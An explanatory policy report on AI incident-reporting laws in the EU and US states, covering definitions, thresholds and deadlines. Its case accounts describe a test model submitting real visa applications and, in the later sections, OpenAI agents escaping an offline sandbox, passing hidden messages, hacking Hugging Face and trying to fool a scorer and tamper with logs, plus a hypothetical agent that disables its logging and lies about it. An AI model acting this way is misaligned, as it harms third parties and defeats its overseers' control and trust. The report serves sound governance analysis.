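# Incident reporting rules for advanced AI: deadlines, thresholds and recipients across jurisdictions

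## What a duty to report AI incidents consists of, and where one exists

A duty to report AI incidents legally requires a company that develops or supplies AI systems to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with one of them. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have had comparable duties for decades, but the idea is recent for the most capable AI models. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had a mandate covering general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

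One argument for mandatory reporting is that the developer holds the information. It runs the tests, keeps the logs and receives the complaints. Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that policymakers could write better-targeted rules if developers shared what they know. Users rarely report problems to government themselves. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Private groups run public databases of AI incidents, but these often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

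Several of the incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 came to light because a company disclosed them. In October Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that, in May and again in August. The department processed none of the applications, and the government learned of them from Anthropic, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In July OpenAI had announced that its agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Outside researchers have also since identified further incidents that allegedly involve OpenAI-linked agents, as Merken and Scarcella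 (2026) note in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides whether to report an incident, when, and in how much detail. A reporting duty takes some of those decisions away from the company, and how many depends on how the duty is drafted.

### The parts of a duty

Any such duty has six parts, and the visa applications are a handy case for seeing what each has to settle.

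The first element of a reporting duty is who must report. Anthropic had built the model and was also running it, so it was the only candidate. Often a different company runs the model, and the evidence is then split between the two companies. A law can also let people report without obliging them to. California's bill, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires the state to take reports from members of the public as well as from developers.

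The trigger is the event or finding that makes a report compulsory, and the threshold is how severe or likely a harm must be before the trigger is met. A trigger that requires injury would not cover the twenty half-finished forms, which injured nobody, but one based on a model's departure from its instructions probably would. The clock is the time allowed and the moment from which it runs. If it runs from the event, a developer that notices in September what its model did in May is late before it learns of the incident. Running it from discovery gives a developer with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring.

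The recipient is the authority or person to whom the report must go. The State Department was the affected party in the visa case, but it is not necessarily the right office to judge whether the same model might do something worse elsewhere.

Rules differ on what an incident report must contain. A California report must cover the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU's Code of Practice, a rulebook that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires far more: a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns the developer has noticed and the corrective measures. This comparison draws on a summary of the frontier AI laws by METR, which evaluates AI models.

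The last element of the duty is the consequence, which covers what the authority does with a report and what happens to a company that fails to file one. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

The parts of a reporting duty constrain each other. A rule that sets a short deadline and also requires root causes leads to guesswork, because engineers seldom know within days why a model did what it did. Wei and Heim suggest staged reporting for severe incidents, in which a brief first notice lets the authority decide whether to respond and the investigation follows at its own pace.

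### Reporting, sharing and response

People also use "incident reporting" to refer to two related activities, information sharing and incident response. The clearest attempt to separate the three is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief published in May 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

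Information sharing, in the Forum's usage, is continuous, goes in many directions, and needs no triggering event. In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange findings about flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law usually requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff.

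Mixing them up causes practical problems. If describing a flaw to competitors triggers a duty to report it, a company has a good reason to keep quiet. And passing a reporting law does not give a government people who can act on the reports. The Forum makes both points, and both seem right.

It also concludes, more contestably, that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary sharing rather than in mandatory reports. Too many trivial reports can indeed obscure the serious ones, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report more under a wider trigger. Wei and Heim, by contrast, count near misses as incidents and treat learning from them as one of the main purposes of a reporting system, though they too observe that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary.

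### Three purposes that favour different designs

Much of the disagreement about reporting rules is really disagreement about what the reports are for.

One purpose of incident reporting is emergency warning, which lets the authority learn of an incident while it can still limit the harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) sets out a compulsory regime with this aim. It argues that frontier AI, like civilian nuclear power, aviation and certain life-science research, poses extreme risks to national security. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly listed the misuse of AI to develop biological weapons among incidents that may require an urgent response. A warning system should have few triggers, all of them grave, and a very short deadline, and it should require very little information. The recipient must be able to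 act or to find someone who can. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, is a single point of contact for many kinds of accident. Callers do not have to know which agency is responsible, because the center passes reports of railway accidents to the railroad regulator and reports of ecological ones to the Environmental Protection Agency.

Reporting meant for learning needs nearly the reverse. Severe harms are rare, so an authority that wants to understand how systems fail needs detailed reports of the many events that hurt nobody, from people who feel safe describing their own mistakes. Speed matters much less. The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identities from the reports, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions,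 cannot use them for enforcement. Copying this design does not guarantee the same result. US railways got a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to participate, because developers compete hard and guard technical details.

The third purpose is to hold companies to account. For this, reports must name the company and go to a body with power over it, and failing to report must carry a penalty. Definitions have to be exact, because companies will exploit any gaps. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) on US data-breach laws. Where states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practices. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data,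 and companies failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. These figures are some evidence that compulsory reporting can change companies' conduct, though deterrence is only one possible explanation and data theft is very different from a misbehaving AI model.

Wei and Heim find that systems combining learning with accountability are rare because people who expect a fine are less forthcoming. Hoefer describes the same difficulty for companies, whose candid accounts of what failed and what their engineers knew at the time are as useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as to people trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal instead of one system for all three.

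The AI laws have mostly not taken that route. The EU Code calls for the root-cause analysis needed for learning, but the analysis goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that also enforces the rules. California's much shorter reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which suits a warning, and the state attaches fines, which suit accountability. An authority there will learn that something happened but may not learn much about why.

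### Seven dimensions of design

Wei and Heim arrived at these views by comparing reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sort the design choices into seven dimensions.

- Policy goal: learning about safety, or accountability for harm. (They leave emergencies outside their framework.)
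- Actors: who submits reports and who receives them, from users and victims to companies and governments.
- Type of incident: safety (the system harms people or property), security (someone attacks the system) or rights (the system causes, for instance, a violation of civil liberties).
- Level of risk materialisation: how far events have moved towards harm.
- Enforcement: voluntary reporting, or reporting that the law compels.
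- Anonymity: whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or unknown even to the recipient.
- Post-reporting actions: sharing the information, disclosing it publicly, auditing the company, or taking regulatory action.

A law can set its reporting trigger at any of four stages, and the earlier the stage, the more reports it will bring in. The first is a hazard, a dangerous condition in the system, such as a weakness that lets users talk a model out of its safeguards. Releasing the model exposes the outside world to the hazard, creating what Wei and Heim call a situation. If someone then exploits the weakness to plan an attack, it is a near miss if they give up and a harm event if the attack takes place.

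The framework has no separate dimension for deadlines or for the content of a report, although a company's lawyers are likely to spend the most time on those. It is better at showing how little variety there is among current AI laws, all of which require a company to report to a government. Older industries collect reports from a wider range of people. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and reports about pesticide injuries come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories. California's channel for the public is a small step in that direction, as is a provision in the EU Code that requires developers to tell users and downstream companies where they can report. Otherwise, the AI laws rely on companies, which have the most information about an incident but often also the most to lose by sharing it.

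### Whom the laws bind, and from when

| Law | Who must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | 2 August 2025 (enforceable since 2 August 2026) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI systems for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 training operations) | 1 January 2026 |
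| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |

In early December 2026, then, two of these five duties are in force, and two more begin within the month.

The computing threshold for the EU's duty is a tenth of the threshold for the American ones, and the duty covers any developer whose model is or will be on offer in the EU. The threshold only creates a presumption, so the AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, but the Act still binds it, and it must show by other means that it complies.

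Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use (hiring, for example) rather than the power of the model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to the two dates in the table (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

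SB 53 distinguishes frontier developers from "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and published summaries disagree about which must report incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the duty to large developers, while METR and another law firm, ZwillGen, say it covers every frontier developer. The bill's own summary supports the broader reading, since it uses the word "large" only for a different duty, submitting assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. New York also requires all frontier developers to report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that doesn't report breaks the law but doesn't face that fine.

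New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law closely follows California's in whom it covers. Its most distinctive requirement, a yearly independent audit of large developers, does not start until 2028.

No US federal statute imposes a comparable duty, as Merken and Scarcella established in September 2026, and Congress has not created one since. Other federal rules cover some incidents indirectly. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors, and companies in sectors such as healthcare and finance must give notice when personal information leaks. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach, no effect on investors and no injured consumer, may not have to disclose it under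 any of these rules. The visa applications seem to be such a case. In October, the White House's new AI task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no law backs this demand.

Bills in Congress would mandate AI incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July, would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The most recent proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still an outline on 19 November, when its sponsors asked for comments on the unfinished text. It would set minimum reporting requirements that states could exceed (Office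 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). New York has already prepared for a federal rule by allowing its regulator to accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues thought the shape of any congressional action on AI was still unclear and that the states might move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

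## Which harms must be reported in the EU and the US states

The EU defines reportable incidents by the kind of harm, and a single death can be enough. California, New York and Illinois instead list ways a frontier model can go wrong, most of which count only once someone has died or been injured. Developers must therefore report some events in the EU that they need not report in these states, and at least one kind of event in the states but not in the EU.

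### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the AI Act starts from any incident or malfunction of an AI system. The event counts as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
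- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The fullest explanation of these words is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for providers of high-risk systems. In the client alert *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins noted the draft's many placeholders and expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's web page *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still offered only the draft, and the high-risk duties have since been postponed, so finishing it is no longer urgent. The Commission could still change any of the interpretations below.

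The words "incident or malfunction" cover almost anything. The draft's examples include misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The definition is narrowed by the harm that must result.

"Directly or indirectly" means that harm counts even if the AI system is not its immediate cause. In one of the Commission's examples, software misreads a medical scan, and a patient is harmed because a doctor relies on the reading. The Commission would hold the provider responsible only for harm from using the system for its intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

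The threshold for "serious" harm to health is fairly low. Harm qualifies if it results in a hospital admission or a longer hospital stay, temporary impairment of a bodily function, or a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities.

The bar for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Seriousness is easy to show, since the draft gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example, but irreversibility is harder. The Commission's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of soil or water, the loss of essential records that nobody can reconstruct, and the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. A day-long nationwide blackout would not meet this criterion if the grid came back undamaged, though deaths during the blackout would fall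 under the health criterion.

The rights limb, by contrast, is worded too broadly. It lacks the word "serious", so on its face a single unlawful decision about one person would count. The Commission proposes to cover only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. This is sensible policy, but it strains the text and fits poorly with another passage of the draft, which gives one person being refused a loan as an example of indirect harm. The OECD's parallel definition does require a "serious" violation of rights, so the Commission is in effect adding a word that the EU's legislators left out.

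The draft's test for serious property damage is muddled. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the cost is "not decisive", yet that cost must exceed 5% of the purchase price. The test for environmental damage draws on EU environmental law and depends on the damage's extent, duration and reversibility.

Several exceptions narrow the Article 73 duty. Providers of AI medical devices report only rights infringements under it, because the medical-device rules cover the rest. The draft applies the same limit to AI that helps run electricity, water, gas or road traffic, where other EU laws already require reports. Few infrastructure disruptions would therefore have to be reported under Article 73. The article does not apply to AI built into cars and aircraft.

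### How the Code of Practice adapts the definition

The Act's definition covers AI systems, but the duty on the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) concerns models, which other companies build into systems. The Commission's draft acknowledges this gap and refers model developers to the Code. The relevant part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) keeps the Act's four outcomes but ties them to the direct or indirect "involvement" of the developer's model. It includes mental as well as physical harm to health. Developers must report even when they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved.

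The Code adds a fifth item, a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The item also covers a model that copies itself out. A breach is reportable even if it causes no injury or damage. The commitment applies throughout a model's life, so the theft of an unreleased model should count too.

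The legal basis for this addition is slightly uncertain. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails wherever the Act defines a term, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention security breaches. Companies that signed the Code have promised to report them anyway. Whether Meta, which did not sign, must report them may depend on separate Commission guidelines about how the term applies to models.

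### The states' "critical safety incident"

The three states share one definition with four categories, almost word for word. It appears in AGORA's unofficial copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

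| Category of critical safety incident | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

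The harm requirement was partly a late change. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

Catastrophic risk enters the definition twice, once as the thing that materialises and once as the thing that deception must increase. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. (An earlier New York text set the first figure at 100.) The size of the harm is not enough, because it must also arise by one of three routes:

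- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws also exclude some risks that would otherwise qualify. They exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage in New York, and an analysis by the California State Assembly confirms the same for California.

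It is not quite clear when a catastrophic risk has "materialised". Suppose a model helps someone build a biological weapon that could have killed thousands, but the weapon works badly and kills three people. On a strict reading, the risk was of more than 50 casualties, so it did not materialise. On a looser reading, the dangerous event did happen, and the three deaths are "harm resulting from" it. The strict reading seems more natural, but a cautious developer would report the incident.

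None of the three laws defines "loss of control." One injured person is enough for that category, so whether an incident must be reported may depend largely on how a court interprets the phrase.

The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. For example, an AI agent working inside the company that built it might switch off the logging of its own actions and tell its supervisors that logging is on. A report is due only if all of the following hold:

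- The model used "deceptive techniques". The state laws do not define these. The EU's Code does define deception, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and it includes deliberate underperformance by a model that notices a test. An agent that openly ignores an instruction has probably not deceived anyone.
- It used them against its developer. Lying to a customer does not count.
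- It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The word "to" suggests a purpose, which is hard to establish in a model. The agent that switches off logging seems a clear enough case, but an agent that invents a test result to look competent is much less so.
- The episode took place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Deception in a test built to tempt the model into deceiving is exempt. If the same behaviour turns up during a test of, say, programming skill, the exemption does not seem to apply, because nobody designed that test to bring deception out.
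- The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has to conclude that the episode reveals a greater chance of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

The last condition will probably decide most cases. The laws give no numerical threshold or method for applying it, and the developer makes the first judgement. A developer could accept every other point about the agent and still conclude that a single instance of switching off a log file doesn't demonstrate anything about catastrophic risk.

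The EU's rules have no counterpart to this category. If the agent's deception leads to no security breach and none of the four harms, the Code requires no incident report. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the legal definitions with those used by the OECD and by public incident databases. They found that most policy definitions, including the EU Act's, depend on harm that has happened, while the databases tend to include harm that nearly happened. California's definition includes some of each, as does the EU's once the Code's item on security breaches is counted. None of the laws they examined defines "incident" on its own. They consider differences between legal definitions a bigger problem than differences between researchers' classification schemes, because a database can use several schemes at once but a legal definition determines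 what a company must do.

### Four hypothetical cases

In each case, we assume that the developer has signed the Code, that its model exceeds the EU and US computing thresholds, and that all three state laws apply, as they will from January 2027. The Article 73 duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest and applies to the provider of the high-risk system, which may be a different company from the developer.

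| Case | EU, Code of Practice | EU, Article 73 | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death after chatbot advice | Yes, if the developer suspects a link | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system | Probably not |
| Stolen weights, no injury yet | Yes | No | No |
| Day-long hospital outage, fully repaired | Not for the outage alone | Not for the outage alone | No |
| Discriminatory refusals of benefits | Probably, if widespread | Yes, if on a large scale | No |

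In the first case, a man asks a general-purpose chatbot how to stop taking a prescription drug, follows the answer and dies. Under the Code, one death is enough to require a report, and the only real doubt is whether the advice led to it. Article 73 would not normally apply, because a general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system. If a company sold the chatbot as a medical device, the death would fall under the medical-device rules instead.

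In this case nobody has stolen the model, it has not deceived its developer, and one death is far short of a catastrophe under the state laws, so the only remaining category is loss of control. If the developer had instructed the chatbot never to discuss doses, a lawyer might argue that it had lost control of the model. But almost every bad answer departs from what the developer intended, so that reading would make the rest of the definition redundant. All three states also require notice of an imminent risk of death within 24 hours, but only if the event is already a critical safety incident, so that rule does not by itself make this death reportable.

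Suppose next that thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed. The Code requires a report. It does not define a "serious" breach, but the theft of a leading model would almost certainly qualify. In the three states, the developer owes no incident report until the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then the thieves may have been running the model for months, and the developer may be the last to learn what they did with it. State law could require a report without any injury if the model had copied itself out by deceiving the company's monitoring, since the deception category does not require one.

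An AI system that manages a hospital's admissions and records might fail for a day, forcing staff to work on paper and ambulances to go elsewhere, before everything is restored the next morning. This disruption is probably serious, but it isn't irreversible, so it doesn't meet the EU's infrastructure criterion. It would meet that criterion if the failure destroyed patient records that nobody can restore, which is one of the draft's examples. If the provider cannot yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible, the Commission still expects an initial report. The failure would also be reportable if a patient in a diverted ambulance became seriously ill because of the delay, since the system would have indirectly harmed someone's health. If a model caused the outage by carrying out a cyberattack, the Code's item on security breaches applies. The hospital may also have to report the outage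 under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers severe disruption of services whether or not it is reversible. In the US states, a report would be due only if a patient was hurt and the failure amounted to a loss of control.

The EU and the US states differ most on the benefits case, in which a welfare agency uses AI to assess claims and the system wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group. Assessing eligibility for public benefits is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so once Article 73 applies, the system's provider must report if there are enough refusals to meet the Commission's "large scale" test. If the system runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer may also have to report under the Code. The Code covers rights infringements without any condition about scale, and the Commission's narrow reading comes from a document that expressly does not deal with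 models. A single refusal could therefore count in theory, though it is doubtful that the AI Office wants such reports.

In California, New York and Illinois, discriminatory refusals of payments would not have to be reported, however many there were. Discrimination is not one of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise under those states' laws, even if the lost payments exceeded $1 billion and counted as lost property.

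### Proving that a model caused the harm

In most of these cases the answer depends on what caused the harm, which is hard to establish for a model that mainly produces text. The Commission's draft uses the legal "but for" test, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This works tolerably well for a misread scan, because another radiologist can look at the image again. For the man and his prescription drug, an investigator would have to work out what he would have done without the chatbot. He might have found the same advice on a web forum, or stopped taking the drug anyway. A chatbot with a very large number of users will also have talked to many people shortly before they died, just by coincidence.

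Discrimination is difficult in another way, because thousands of decisions together can show that a system disfavours a group but may not show which applicants would have received benefits under a fair system.

The evidence is also usually scattered. The developer may have the conversation, a coroner may know the cause of death, and the company that built the app may have records of what happened in between. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm. They cite research on cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An injury to a user at home should be even harder for a monitor to detect. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* therefore agree to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

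Under Article 73, a provider also may not alter a system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Under the draft, factors to consider include whether the provider overwrote training data, disabled monitoring tools or modified log files.

Legislators have mostly dealt with the uncertainty by requiring less proof. In the EU, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. In New York and Illinois, the duty to report begins once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In California, it begins when the developer "discovers" an incident. The law there states no standard of belief, so a company has more room to keep investigating before it concludes that it has discovered one.

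The low standard seems right for a duty to notify, because an authority can compare several weak reports about similar deaths, while each developer sees only its own. But some reports made under it will turn out to describe coincidences.

The state laws also require a weaker causal link than an earlier version of New York's law did. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that the earlier version required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it. The final law requires only that the developer's activity with the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

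The exclusions can still make it unclear whether a developer must report. A developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen can argue that a textbook contained much the same instructions. If that is true, the help never posed a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and there may be no incident to report. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so a company can report on a reasonable belief and still contest the blame later.

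Even when the cause is clear, somebody has to decide how many incidents there were. Sidhu and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or many separate deployments. The count matters in the three states, where the 50 casualties or $1 billion must come from "a single incident". If an AI agent acting without supervision tricked two million people out of $600 each, the losses would total $1.2 billion. Treated as one incident, the thefts would be a catastrophe that the developer must report within days, but no report would be due if each theft counted separately.

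## Events that come close to harm, and whether they should count

Nearly all the definitions compared so far require a death, an injury or some other harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* contains two that do not. Three US agencies published it in October 2026: NIST, the federal standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices are voluntary, but the definitions name events that the state laws mostly miss.

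### Control incidents and near misses

A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. Those limits may define the agent's task or keep humans in a position to oversee it, and they may be explicit or merely implicit. The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. (The document itself speaks of "super intelligence" agents, which is the current administration's term for advanced AI.)

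A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. It would probably count as a near miss if an agent found a stray password to another system, wrote in its notes that the password might be useful, and then finished its task without using it.

The agencies therefore judge a near miss by how close it came to a loss of control, whereas the state laws mostly concern deaths and injuries. If an agent breaks out of a test and hurts nobody, that is a full control incident under the federal definition but at most a near miss by the standards of California law. Advocates of near-miss reporting usually use the term more broadly, for any event that caused no reportable harm but foreseeably could have.

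A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines, roughly, as an event that unlawfully endangers information or a computer system, or that violates security rules. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outsiders or moves machinery in ways it should not may cause only a control incident. Thieves who copy a model's weights cause only a cybersecurity incident, because no agent did anything.

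"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys commands hidden in a web page, or a model misbehaves on cue because someone secretly trained it to, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. They don't explain this exclusion at length, but it is probably because the two kinds of incident require different investigations. If an attacker steered the agent, investigators need to find the attacker and fix the vulnerability, whereas if nobody did, they need to examine how the developer trained and contained the model. Hoefer observes that the two can produce similar headlines, and a collection of reports that mixed them would be a poor guide to either.

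The exclusion has a drawback, because a developer may not know for some time whether anyone was steering its agent. Much also depends on what counts as "significant". The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work and for now ask each organisation to draw up its own.

### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release, and for much of this training it wanted the agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the messages, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*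 (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The security team closed the gaps it knew about and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the messages.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, to see what the models could do at full strength. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck on these looked for the answers, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and began breaking into its systems on 10 July. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents found the shared messages and about 700 joined the attack. A few declined, and one of them called the others' actions clearly unethical.

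Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July before it knew whose agents were responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly described the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident".

This was a very clear control incident, because OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and they got around the restriction without any human telling them to. It was also a cybersecurity incident, and for several days Hugging Face could recognize it only as that, since it knew the target but not the source.

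Individual agents are harder to classify than the group. One agent paused to consider whether breaking into Hugging Face was authorised, then continued after another agent posted a "GO". If that second agent counts as an adversarial source, the first was acting on instructions. The federal definition avoids most of this difficulty by covering "one or more" agents, so the group can be judged as a whole.

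### The breach under state law

By the end of July, Arnold and Llerena had tested the breach against the state definition of a critical safety incident (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Three of the four categories did not apply because nobody had died or been injured. The fourth was deception of the developer, and they found every part of it open to argument.

The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like using deceptive techniques against the company. But they might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. Better evidence came in late August, when METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had invited. According to the summary in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents'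 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. This evidence makes the first condition much easier to meet.

The law also requires that the model deceived its developer *to subvert* the developer's controls or monitoring. By getting onto the internet the agents certainly subverted a control, but that took hacking and not necessarily deceit. The deceit was aimed at the scorer, and it is debatable whether software that marks a test is a "control" at all. Logs are a more natural fit for "monitoring". Even so, the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, so they may have falsified records to get a better mark and not to escape notice. (OpenAI's scorer did not in fact make that check.)

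The next condition exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this exemption as decisive because, it says, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems to be a misreading, since ExploitGym tests hacking in a closed environment, not deception. Arnold and Llerena likewise see no sign that anyone designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

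Finally, the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest requirement to meet. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far less than the law's definition of a catastrophe requires. They add that any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk to some degree, so greater hacking skill alone can't be enough.

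They understate the case for the other side. The statute lists three routes to catastrophe, and the agents' conduct fits two of them, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. After saying so in public, it would be awkward for the company to tell a regulator that the same event demonstrated no increase in risk. It could, however, argue that the danger came from the unusual conditions of the test, citing its later finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT.

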